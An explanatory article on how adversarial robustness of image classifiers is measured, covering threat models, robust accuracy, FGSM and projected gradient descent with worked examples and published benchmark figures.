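# White-box, multi-step, adaptive attacks: how robustness is measured in adversarial vision research

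## Adversarial examples and what the test measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". The best classifiers are neural networks, which are very accurate on ordinary photographs but easy to fool. Someone who knows how a network works can change its answer by altering the numbers in a picture file by amounts too small for a person to notice. MIT's course notes *lecture 11* show a photograph of a pig that a model labels an airliner after invisible noise is added. An adversarial example is an input, like this one, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under such changes.

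Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, counted over 3,000 papers on attacks and defenses since their previous survey, which ran to the start of 2018. Security is the obvious reason for this research, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give two more. The first is to measure the gap between people and machines, which is small on many recognition tasks but enormous under attack. The second is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random tries, a test with a million random tries has less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An attacker who searches for it may find it quickly, and if a strong attacker can't, that is decent evidence that it won't happen by chance either.

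### Scores, loss and the gradient of the image

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

The network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for ship. The probability of cat is then about 71%. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class.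 In this example, it is about 0.35. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 1.4 for cat and 1.6 for dog, the loss rises to about 0.84 and the answer changes to dog.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. For each weight, the training program computes how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the program uses it to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed instead and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has 3,072 slopes, one for each color value. Changing the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss makes the correct class less probable. The attacker's goal is a wrong answer, but the answer stays the same under most tiny changes and then jumps, so it has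 no useful slope. The attacker uses the loss to guide the search because it changes smoothly.

A linear classifier gives the simplest illustration of why tiny changes are enough. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so its gradient with respect to the image is the list of weights. If all 3,072 weights have the same size, some positive and some negative, an attacker who moves every value by 8 levels out of 255, each in the direction that lowers the score, shifts the score by about 96 times the size of one weight. Random noise of the same strength pushes half the terms up and half down, so the typical shift is less than twice the size of one weight. Deep networks are not linear, but the chain rule gives their gradient too, by multiplying slopes layer by layer from the output back to the pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers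 also have adversarial examples, which many readers had taken for a flaw specific to deep networks.

### The discovery

Two groups published the basic finding in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues approached it from computer security in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later. They studied classifiers that separate malicious from legitimate inputs by the sign of a continuous score. Earlier work on evading such systems had covered only linear and "convex-inducing" classifiers. Biggio and colleagues searched for the input with the most legitimate-looking score within a maximum distance of a given malicious input. Their algorithm takes a step along the gradient, moves the point back to the maximum distance if the step exceeds it, and repeats until the score stops improving. An optional term pulls the search toward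 regions where known legitimate samples are common, since the score is unreliable where there is no data and the search can get stuck there. They demonstrated the method on handwritten digits and then on malware in PDF files, against support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks, and concluded that an attacker could easily evade such detectors.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed the effect in deep image classifiers. They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it while keeping the image valid. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard optimization routine. They altered a set of photographs that AlexNet had recognized correctly so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average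 distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two levels out of 255.

Their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of small gray images of handwritten digits, show that adversarial changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%. Examples made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also caused a smaller one, with 100 units per layer, to err 20.3% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some examples worked even against networks trained on entirely separate data, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

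### Distances and datasets

Testing robustness to slight changes requires a numerical definition of "slight." The difference between the altered picture and the original is a list of 3,072 changes, and researchers mostly measure its size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change in the list. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance allowed. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, no color value may change by more than 8 of its 255 levels, but all of them may change by that much at once.

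The two distances allow different attacks. On a 32 by 32 color picture, a common ℓ2 budget is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to change one color value by about 127 levels, far more than the 8 levels allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Spreading the same ℓ2 budget evenly over the picture would change each value by only 2.3 levels. Changing every value by 8 levels, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. So robust accuracy measured with one distance can't be converted into robust accuracy for the other.

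Most published figures are for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10, by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 color pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is small enough that researchers can attack the whole test set. ImageNet has larger photographs and, in its standard version, 1,000 classes, some of them very similar. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark that it may not mean much if a model mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman, so they required their ImageNet attacks to produce a particular wrong class, picked at random. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

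### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the worst case per image

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines the ideal measure of accuracy under attack as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure, and accuracy under attack can never exceed clean accuracy.

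Nobody can compute the ideal figure for a large network. Even for networks with a single layer the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. In practice, evaluators run a set of attacks and count the images that survive. Robust accuracy as papers report it is therefore the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after every attack tried. Written out, for a set of attacks A:

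robust accuracy = mean over images x of ( minimum over attacks a in A of correct(a(x)) )

Here a(x) is the picture that attack a makes from x, and correct(·) is 1 if the model classifies the picture correctly and 0 if not. The minimum is 1 only if every attack in the set fails on the image. The order of the two operations matters. Suppose, for example, that a test has ten images and the model classifies all of them correctly before the attacks. Attack A makes the model misclassify images 1 to 4, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 6.

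| Images | After attack A | After attack B | Worst case per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3–4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5–6 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 7–10 | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The correct robust accuracy is 40%, because six of the ten images have a known adversarial example. A paper that ran both attacks and reported the lower of the two accuracies would give 60%.

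*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how large the error can be. If each of n attacks breaks a different one of n images, and n is large, the model still classifies nearly all the images correctly under any single attack, but its accuracy is zero when an image counts as correct only if it withstands every attack. A table that lists many attacks side by side can also suggest that a model is strong because it does well in most columns, even though an attacker will use whichever attack works. Carlini and colleagues also recommend the per-image measure, though they add that in practice the single strongest attack often gives a very close figure.

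The rule assumes that an attacker can try many attacks on an image and keep the best result. Goodfellow concedes that this may overestimate real attackers, who may have little time or may face a service that bans accounts for suspicious attempts. Someone with a copy of the model can avoid the bans by testing attacks on that copy first. The time limit is a fair objection when estimating how likely a particular attack is in practice, but a weaker one when testing whether the model is right everywhere within the budget, as the definition requires.

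### Why the figure is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, because anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and check. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have taken steps of the wrong size, stopped too early or followed a misleading gradient. In the ten-image test, images 7 to 10 count as robust only because A and B both failed on them. A third attack might break image 7 and lower the figure to 30%, but no further attack could raise it. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to break a defense, while the defender has to show that none can work.

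The gap between the bound and the true value can be large. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with an extensive run of projected gradient descent (PGD), the basic multi-step attack, and reported a difference of more than 22 percentage points between the two on one MNIST model. Because the model was the same, the difference came from the better search. Testing more images would not have corrected the PGD estimate, since a larger sample makes an average more precise but does not help an attack find the adversarial examples it misses.

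Other methods give a lower bound on robustness by proving that no adversarial example exists within the budget for a given image. According to Croce and colleagues, these certified figures often badly underestimate robustness, especially when the model was not trained for certification. Their benchmark reports only upper bounds, which are usually much closer to the true value.

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and the bound is more informative when the search for adversarial examples is stronger. The accepted test uses white-box, multi-step, adaptive attacks because each property strengthens that search. White-box access gives the attacker the model's internals, so the search can follow the model's own gradients instead of guessing at them. A multi-step attack recomputes the gradient after each small change, because the gradient at the original image is reliable only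 near that image. Researchers design an adaptive attack after the defense is final and with full knowledge of it, because existing attacks can fail against a new defense for reasons unrelated to robustness.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. Its default test is AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. In an April 2026 copy, the last entry for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 is an undefended network with standard training. Its clean accuracy is 94.78% and its robust accuracy is 0.0%. The test gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and here the bound is exact because the true figure cannot be below zero. The four entries just above this network are published defenses, and none has a robust accuracy above 1.35%. One of them has a clean accuracy of 93.79% and a robust accuracy of 0.26%. The top-ranked model has almost the same clean accuracy,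 93.68%, but a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

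## Deciding what the attacker knows and may change

A test of robustness begins with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues count the threat model as part of the defense, because nobody can check a claim of robustness without it. No classifier is robust against an attacker without limits, who can paint over the whole image or edit the network's weights. A testable claim would be that a classifier labels at least 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, even when the attacker has its weights. A single attack that stays within those limits and pushes accuracy below 60% would refute that claim.

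To refute a robustness claim, an attacker must also keep to the threat model it specifies. If researchers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, fooling their model with ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 shows that the model may be of limited use, but does not refute the claim. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked each defense under the threat model its designers had stated.

A threat model should not limit how the attacker searches. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, writes that no reasonable threat model allows 10 or 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run 1,000 by leaving the computer on for longer.

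### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it gives the class the attacker chose. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write these conditions as C(x′) ≠ y and C(x′) = t, where C is the classifier, x′ the altered picture, y the correct class and t the target.

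Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so targeted attacks are harder to carry out. Athalye and colleagues note that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. On CIFAR-10, the defender must prevent the attacker from causing any of the nine wrong predictions, while a targeted attack tests only one of them. A model that withstands attacks with randomly chosen targets may do much worse when any error counts, so CIFAR-10 evaluations normally use the untargeted goal. In other fields, only one kind of error matters. A malware writer, for example, wants malware to be classified as harmless and gains nothing if a harmless program is classified as malicious.

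The attacker's goal also affects how the success rate is calculated. Many papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and the two need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 8,700 of 10,000 images correctly and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 4,000 of these. The model still classifies 4,700 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 47%. Dong and colleagues divide the 4,000 by the 8,700 images the model originally classified correctly, which gives an attack success rate of 46%. For targeted attacks, they divide the number of successes by all 10,000 images.

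### From full access to bare labels

White-box access means that the attacker has everything the defender has, except random numbers that the system has yet to draw. The weights and architecture matter most, because the attacker can use them to compute the gradient. The attacker also has the preprocessing code, since a step such as JPEG compression may erase a change that would have fooled the network. If a detector rejects suspicious pictures, the attacker has the detector and its threshold, the score at which it rejects them. The attacker also knows the training procedure. Training against one attack can make a model resistant to that attack but not to others, so an attacker who knows which one the developers used can pick a different one.

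Hiding only the detector's threshold would help the defender little. An attacker who has the rest of the detector can compute a picture's score, submit the picture and see whether the system rejects it. Each query can halve the range of possible thresholds, so ten queries can shrink it about a thousandfold.

With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Dong and colleagues distinguish three forms, depending on whether the attacker uses a substitute model, the model's output probabilities, or only its predicted labels. "Gray-box" is a looser term for access between black-box and white-box. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) applies it to any attacker who knows some but not all details of the system. A common case is a classifier built on a publicly available network.

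| Access | What the attacker has | How the attacker searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | The whole system, including the defense | Follows the model's own gradient |
| Gray-box | Part of the system, such as a public network inside it | Follows the gradient of that part |
| Black-box, transfer | Training data but no details of the model | Attacks a substitute model and submits the result |
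| Black-box, scores | The class probabilities for each query | Estimates the gradient, or tries random changes and keeps those that help |
| Black-box, labels | Only the answer for each query | Starts from a picture that the model gets wrong and moves it toward the original |

Some of these forms of access require far more queries than others. An attacker who sees scores can estimate one component of the gradient by raising one color value slightly, querying the model and measuring how much the loss changes. Estimating the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture this way takes more than 3,000 queries, one for each color value, while a white-box attacker gets it in one pass through the network. Other methods need fewer queries because they change all the values at random and estimate a useful direction from the results. Square Attack, the query-based member of AutoAttack, does not use gradients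 at all. Attacks that use only labels are slower still, but they can work well. Carlini and colleagues write that one of them, the Boundary Attack, often finds adversarial examples about as close to the original as the best white-box attacks do, but needs many more queries.

Some older evaluations used a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who knows the classifier but doesn't know it has a defense. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for this setting, since resisting such an attacker doesn't show how well the defense will work once people know about it. Carlini and David Wagner had used the setting in an earlier paper, but only to show that some defenses failed even there, and both now discourage others from citing that paper to justify the setting.

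### Why the attacker gets full knowledge

The case for white-box testing has three premises: a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret; secrets leak, and attackers can often work around secrets that don't; and a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands attackers who know less.

The rule against secret designs comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs's principle after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published it in 1883. A cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The owner of a leaked key can quickly make another, but a leaked design compromises everyone who relies on it and may take years to replace. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to black-box threat models too, where the attacker may lack the weights but the defender should not assume the algorithm is secret. The rule is hard to dispute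 in academic work, because a paper that proposes a defense also describes it to potential attackers.

Details of real systems have leaked. Raff and colleagues describe a facial recognition company whose misconfigured web service left its training data and code open to anyone. They also describe Cylance, an anti-virus product that ran on customers' own computers. People worked out from the product which strings its machine learning detector trusted, and pasted those strings into malicious files. Image classifiers are easier to guess than most systems because many companies start from the same public networks.

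Secrecy does make attacks harder, though. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic settings, against 100% with white-box access. But in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on public image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for a larger system, and found that the altered pictures often misled commercial models whose weights they had never seen. The protection secrecy gives therefore varies with the system. It can also shrink when someone publishes a similar model, which would make an evaluation that relied on secrecy out of date even if the evaluated model had not changed.

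The premise about weaker attackers is closer to a matter of logic. Someone with a copy of the model can run every black-box attack on it, so white-box access can only add options. A defense that resists black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones. Dong and colleagues found that defenses based on randomness were generally better at resisting attackers who could only query the model, but white-box attackers can defeat such defenses by averaging over the randomness.

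A model that is truly robust to white-box attacks is also robust to weaker attackers, but the reported robustness figure may not hold against them. If the evaluator's white-box attack follows a misleading gradient, a black-box attack may find adversarial examples that it missed. A white-box evaluation therefore covers weaker attackers only if the evaluator has searched well, and it usually includes some black-box attacks.

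A white-box test, which gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, is the hardest case when researchers are testing the model, but not when they are testing the attack. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods people use to alter their own photographs so that face recognition services fail on them. A white-box test is the easy case for these methods. In practice, the owner of a photograph can rarely inspect the service that will process it, so the method has to work on an unknown model.

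### Keys, random numbers and changing weights

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot learn anything about the secret by querying the system. The attacker may still know how the system uses the secret and how the defender generates it.

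A fixed random vector that the defender adds to the network's output cannot stay secret, because an attacker with a copy of the network can recover it with one query. Suppose the attacker's copy gives a picture logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and the real service returns 2.3, 0.6 and −0.9. Subtracting the first list from the second gives the secret vector, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1.

A key that scrambles the pixels before they reach the network is harder to work out, but it tends to fail the other condition. If the developers trained the network on pictures scrambled with one key, changing the key means retraining. Weights make poor keys for the same reason. Raff and colleagues put the computation needed to train a robust model at 100 to over 1,000 times that of an ordinary one. New weights may not stop an old attack either, since Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples also fool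 networks trained on separate data. A defender may still keep the weights private, but the threat model must then state that the robustness claim holds only while they stay private.

Random numbers that the system draws anew for each picture meet both conditions. Suppose a defense resizes every picture by a random amount before classifying it. The attacker may know the range of sizes and how likely each one is, but not the size that the system will draw next. Athalye and colleagues use this rule. Keeping the next draw secret gives the defender limited protection, because an attacker can often try again. If an altered picture fools the model on 30% of draws, ten submissions give a 97% chance of at least one success. The threat model should therefore specify how many tries the attacker has and whether one success is enough. A random value that the developers drew once and stored, however, is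 part of the model, so a white-box attacker can read it.

Systems that adjust their weights while in use, for instance by adapting to each batch of incoming images, raise the question of whether the attacker or the defender moves last. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit first, because the defender can then collect samples of the attack and train on them. An adapting model can make it seem that the defender always has this advantage.

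The rule for updating the model's weights is part of the design, so the attacker may know it and run it on a copy. If the update depends only on the submitted picture, it is one more step of computation between the picture and the answer, and the attacker can search for a picture that still fools the model after the update. If the update also depends on other people's pictures in the same batch, the attacker knows what such pictures are usually like but not which ones will arrive, as with random draws. An evaluator who computes attacks only on the weights from before the update gives the attacker less than white-box access.

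Scheduled retraining is a slower version of the same idea. Raff and colleagues recommend it because an attack built for the previous model may fail on the new one. This may well help a company in practice, but it does not raise measured white-box robustness, since a white-box attacker always has the current weights.

### Why 8/255

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is about 3.1% of the range from black to full intensity. Some papers write it as 0.031. It allows 17 settings for any color value that isn't close to 0 or 255. A whole picture then has roughly 10^3780 candidates, so evaluators search with gradients instead of checking them all.

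Researchers chose small budgets mainly to keep the correct answer fixed. If the change is small enough, a picture of a cat still shows a cat, and the evaluator can reuse the original label without having a person check every altered image. At 8/255 the original label nearly always stays correct. The exceptions matter only for very robust models, and a later section covers them. Large budgets make the test meaningless. With an ℓ∞ budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, and no classifier could then get more than 10% right on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes.

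A distance limit also turns robustness into a well-defined mathematical quantity. The evaluator can fix the budget and look for the worst picture within it, or look for the smallest change that causes an error:

fixed budget: maximize loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

smallest change: minimize distance(x, x′) over all x′ that f gets wrong

Here f is the model, x the original picture, x′ the altered one and y the correct class. The fixed-budget version gives robust accuracy at one value of ε, and the other gives an average or median distance.

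The budget of 8/255 is a convention, useful mainly because many groups use it and their results can be compared. Dong and colleagues list two well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with this budget, but also a certified one with 2/255. The ImageNet models in their list that have a stated budget used 16/255, four times the 4/255 that is usual today, so older and recent ImageNet figures may not be comparable. Dong and colleagues also found that one defense can beat another at one budget and lose to it at a different one, so they plotted accuracy over a range of budgets.

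### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers use simple tactics to defeat machine learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritized defenses against adversarial examples. When presenting the paper in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

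They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks. Another of their cases is Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The outer layers block the mass querying that black-box attacks depend on. A 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector suggests that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

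This is good evidence about what attackers commonly do, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. A successful gradient-based attack might never reach an incident database, and a page built to look safe to the detector would probably not be among those it was uncertain about. On one of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

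Later papers have raised versions of the same objection. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with the way organizations use AI. They noted that researchers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is part of a larger system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders attacking a network intrusion detector have neither its gradients nor a way to query it, and that they cannot alter traffic freely because its features constrain one another. This last point applies less well to images, since anyone who can upload an image file can set each pixel at will.

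Raff and colleagues take the objection furthest, putting it in terms of cost. They rate white-box evasion "impractical" against a typical company, and gray-box and black-box evasion "realistic". Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. If all errors cost the same, every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one, the robust model is the better choice when z is smaller than A × p. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

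The RobustBench figures make this calculation more realistic. The undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, while the top-ranked model has 93.68% and 73.71%. Leaving training costs aside, the robust model makes fewer errors overall once about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one input in 6,700. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach. They also accept that white-box attacks become a practical threat after a data theft, or when a company ships its model to users.

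One reply to the objection is that adversarial examples exist whether or not anyone computes the gradient, and an attacker can find them by other means. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients runs a similar search but picks candidate changes at random. This is a reasonable assumption rather than a measurement, and it implies that lacking the gradient slows the attacker more than it prevents the attack. The attacks by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues are a more direct answer, since they misled commercial models using gradients computed on public networks and needed none from the target.

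The other reply is that some reasons for measuring robustness involve no attacker. Those given by Carlini and colleagues include finding rare failures and comparing machines with people, and for these purposes it makes no difference what criminals usually do. But for a company deciding how to spend its security budget, Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a defense can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge.

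### Do real attackers keep to a budget?

Gilmer and colleagues objected to the part of the usual threat model that limits the attacker to a small change to a given picture. They sorted attacks by how much freedom the attacker has and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Anything | A face image or mask that unlocks a stolen phone |
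| Anything with the required content | Spam that still carries its advertisement |
| Anything that looks ordinary to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that evades copyright detection |
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |

The last row most closely matches the threat model of more than fifty surveyed defense papers. Many of those papers warn that someone might alter a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but a person who wants to cause a crash has no reason to keep the change small. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

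Gilmer and colleagues add that norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes pixel values along a sharp black-and-white edge by up to 255 levels, far more than a budget of 8 allows. An ℓ∞ limit therefore excludes many changes that people would hardly notice.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and that robustness within it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against an attacker limited to tiny changes will almost certainly fail against one with more freedom. This argument holds for digital images, because an attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one. It is less certain for physical objects. Someone who puts stickers on a sign cannot control individual pixels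 in the camera's image, and so cannot make every change within an ℓ∞ budget.

Gilmer and colleagues criticize only papers that claim to improve security, so their criticism does not apply to using the test as a measure of worst-case behavior. The empty row in their table may also now have an entry. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues agree that simpler tricks have usually worked just as well for attackers, but argue that this changes when people ask an AI system about a picture and trust its answer. The user and the system receive the same file, so the deception works only if the user notices nothing wrong with it. Most of their attacks stayed within a budget of 8/255, but pictures with prominent text needed 32/255.

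That example justifies studying small changes, but small changes do not represent all others. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who present a defense as general to also test it on rotated and shifted images, common image corruptions and increasing amounts of random noise.

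## Running a multi-step attack

Once the evaluators have settled the threat model, the attack is a search for a picture within the budget that the model gets wrong. The cheapest search uses the gradient only once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every color value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

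x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The sign function turns each of the 3,072 slopes into +1 or −1, or into 0 if the slope is zero. A color value with a slight slope therefore moves as far as one with a steep slope. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each value separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing a value less than the limit allows.

### Where one step is enough

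FGSM relies on each slope keeping its sign everywhere within the budget. This is true of a linear classifier with two classes, because its slopes are the same for every picture. Each color value is then most damaging at one end of its allowed range, regardless of the other values. One signed step moves every value to its most damaging end, so no other picture within the budget can do more damage. With more than two classes, the gap between the correct class's score and any one wrong class's score is still linear, so one signed step per wrong class is enough to find the most damaging picture.

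*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested FGSM on logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. The model separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate to 99%. Because FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for a linear model, the remaining 1% is the model's true robust accuracy, not just an upper bound.

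With the same budget, FGSM also made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, so the slopes at the original picture are often a good enough guide. Its failure on the other 10.6% doesn't prove that no alteration within the budget would work. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, so their logits have one set of slopes within a small region of inputs and another set across its border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more of these borders along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and concluded that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That conclusion may be too strong, since neighboring regions can have nearly the same slopes. But the finding is a good reason not to rely on one large step, because the gradient seems especially likely to change along that step.

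### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the large step with many small ones and computes a new gradient before each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Pick a random picture within the budget as the starting point.
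2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every color value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget, or the valid range for pixels, to the nearest allowed value.
5. Go back to the second instruction until the planned number of steps is complete.

As a formula, with x(t) for the picture after t steps and Π for the projection in the fourth instruction:

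x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) )

Suppose a color value starts at 100 and the budget is 8 levels, so it can range from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection brings it back from 109 to 108. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. If the total change becomes longer than ε, the projection scales it down to length ε. Biggio and colleagues used much the same loop in 2013.

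### A worked example

An example with two inputs shows how a single step can miss. The margin of the correct class is its logit minus the highest other logit, so the prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. Let a and b be the changes to two color values, on a scale where the budget allows each to range from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

m(a, b) = 0.6 − 0.5a − 0.1b + 0.5ab

The slope in a is −0.5 + 0.5b, and the slope in b is −0.1 + 0.5a. At the original picture, where both changes are zero, both slopes are negative, so raising either value lowers the margin. One full-size signed step goes to (1, 1). The margin there is 0.5, so the one-step attack fails. The margin would be zero if the slopes had stayed the same, but the last term, 0.5ab, adds 0.5 there despite having no effect on the slopes at the original picture.

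PGD from the same point with steps of 0.25 succeeds on the fourth step:

| Steps taken | (a, b) | Margin | Slope in a | Slope in b | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.60 | −0.50 | −0.10 | a up, b up |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.48 | −0.38 | +0.03 | a up, b down |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.35 | −0.50 | +0.15 | a up, b down |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.16 | −0.63 | +0.28 | a up, b down |
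| 4 | (1, −0.5) | −0.10 | | | prediction has flipped |

The slope in b changes sign when a passes 0.2. After that, raising b increases the correct class's margin, so the attacker has to lower b. FGSM doesn't account for this change because it computes the gradient only at the start. If the attack continues, the fifth step would move a to 1.25, but the projection returns it to 1. The sixth step reaches (1, −1), where the margin is −0.3, the lowest value within the budget.

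Recomputing the gradient matters more here than taking small steps. An attacker who takes full-size steps but recomputes the gradient each time goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and then to (1, −1), and succeeds on the third step.

### One step against many on real networks

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compares the two attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. The networks in this table have the same architecture, but one was trained on ordinary pictures, one on pictures altered by FGSM, and one on pictures altered by PGD.

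| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

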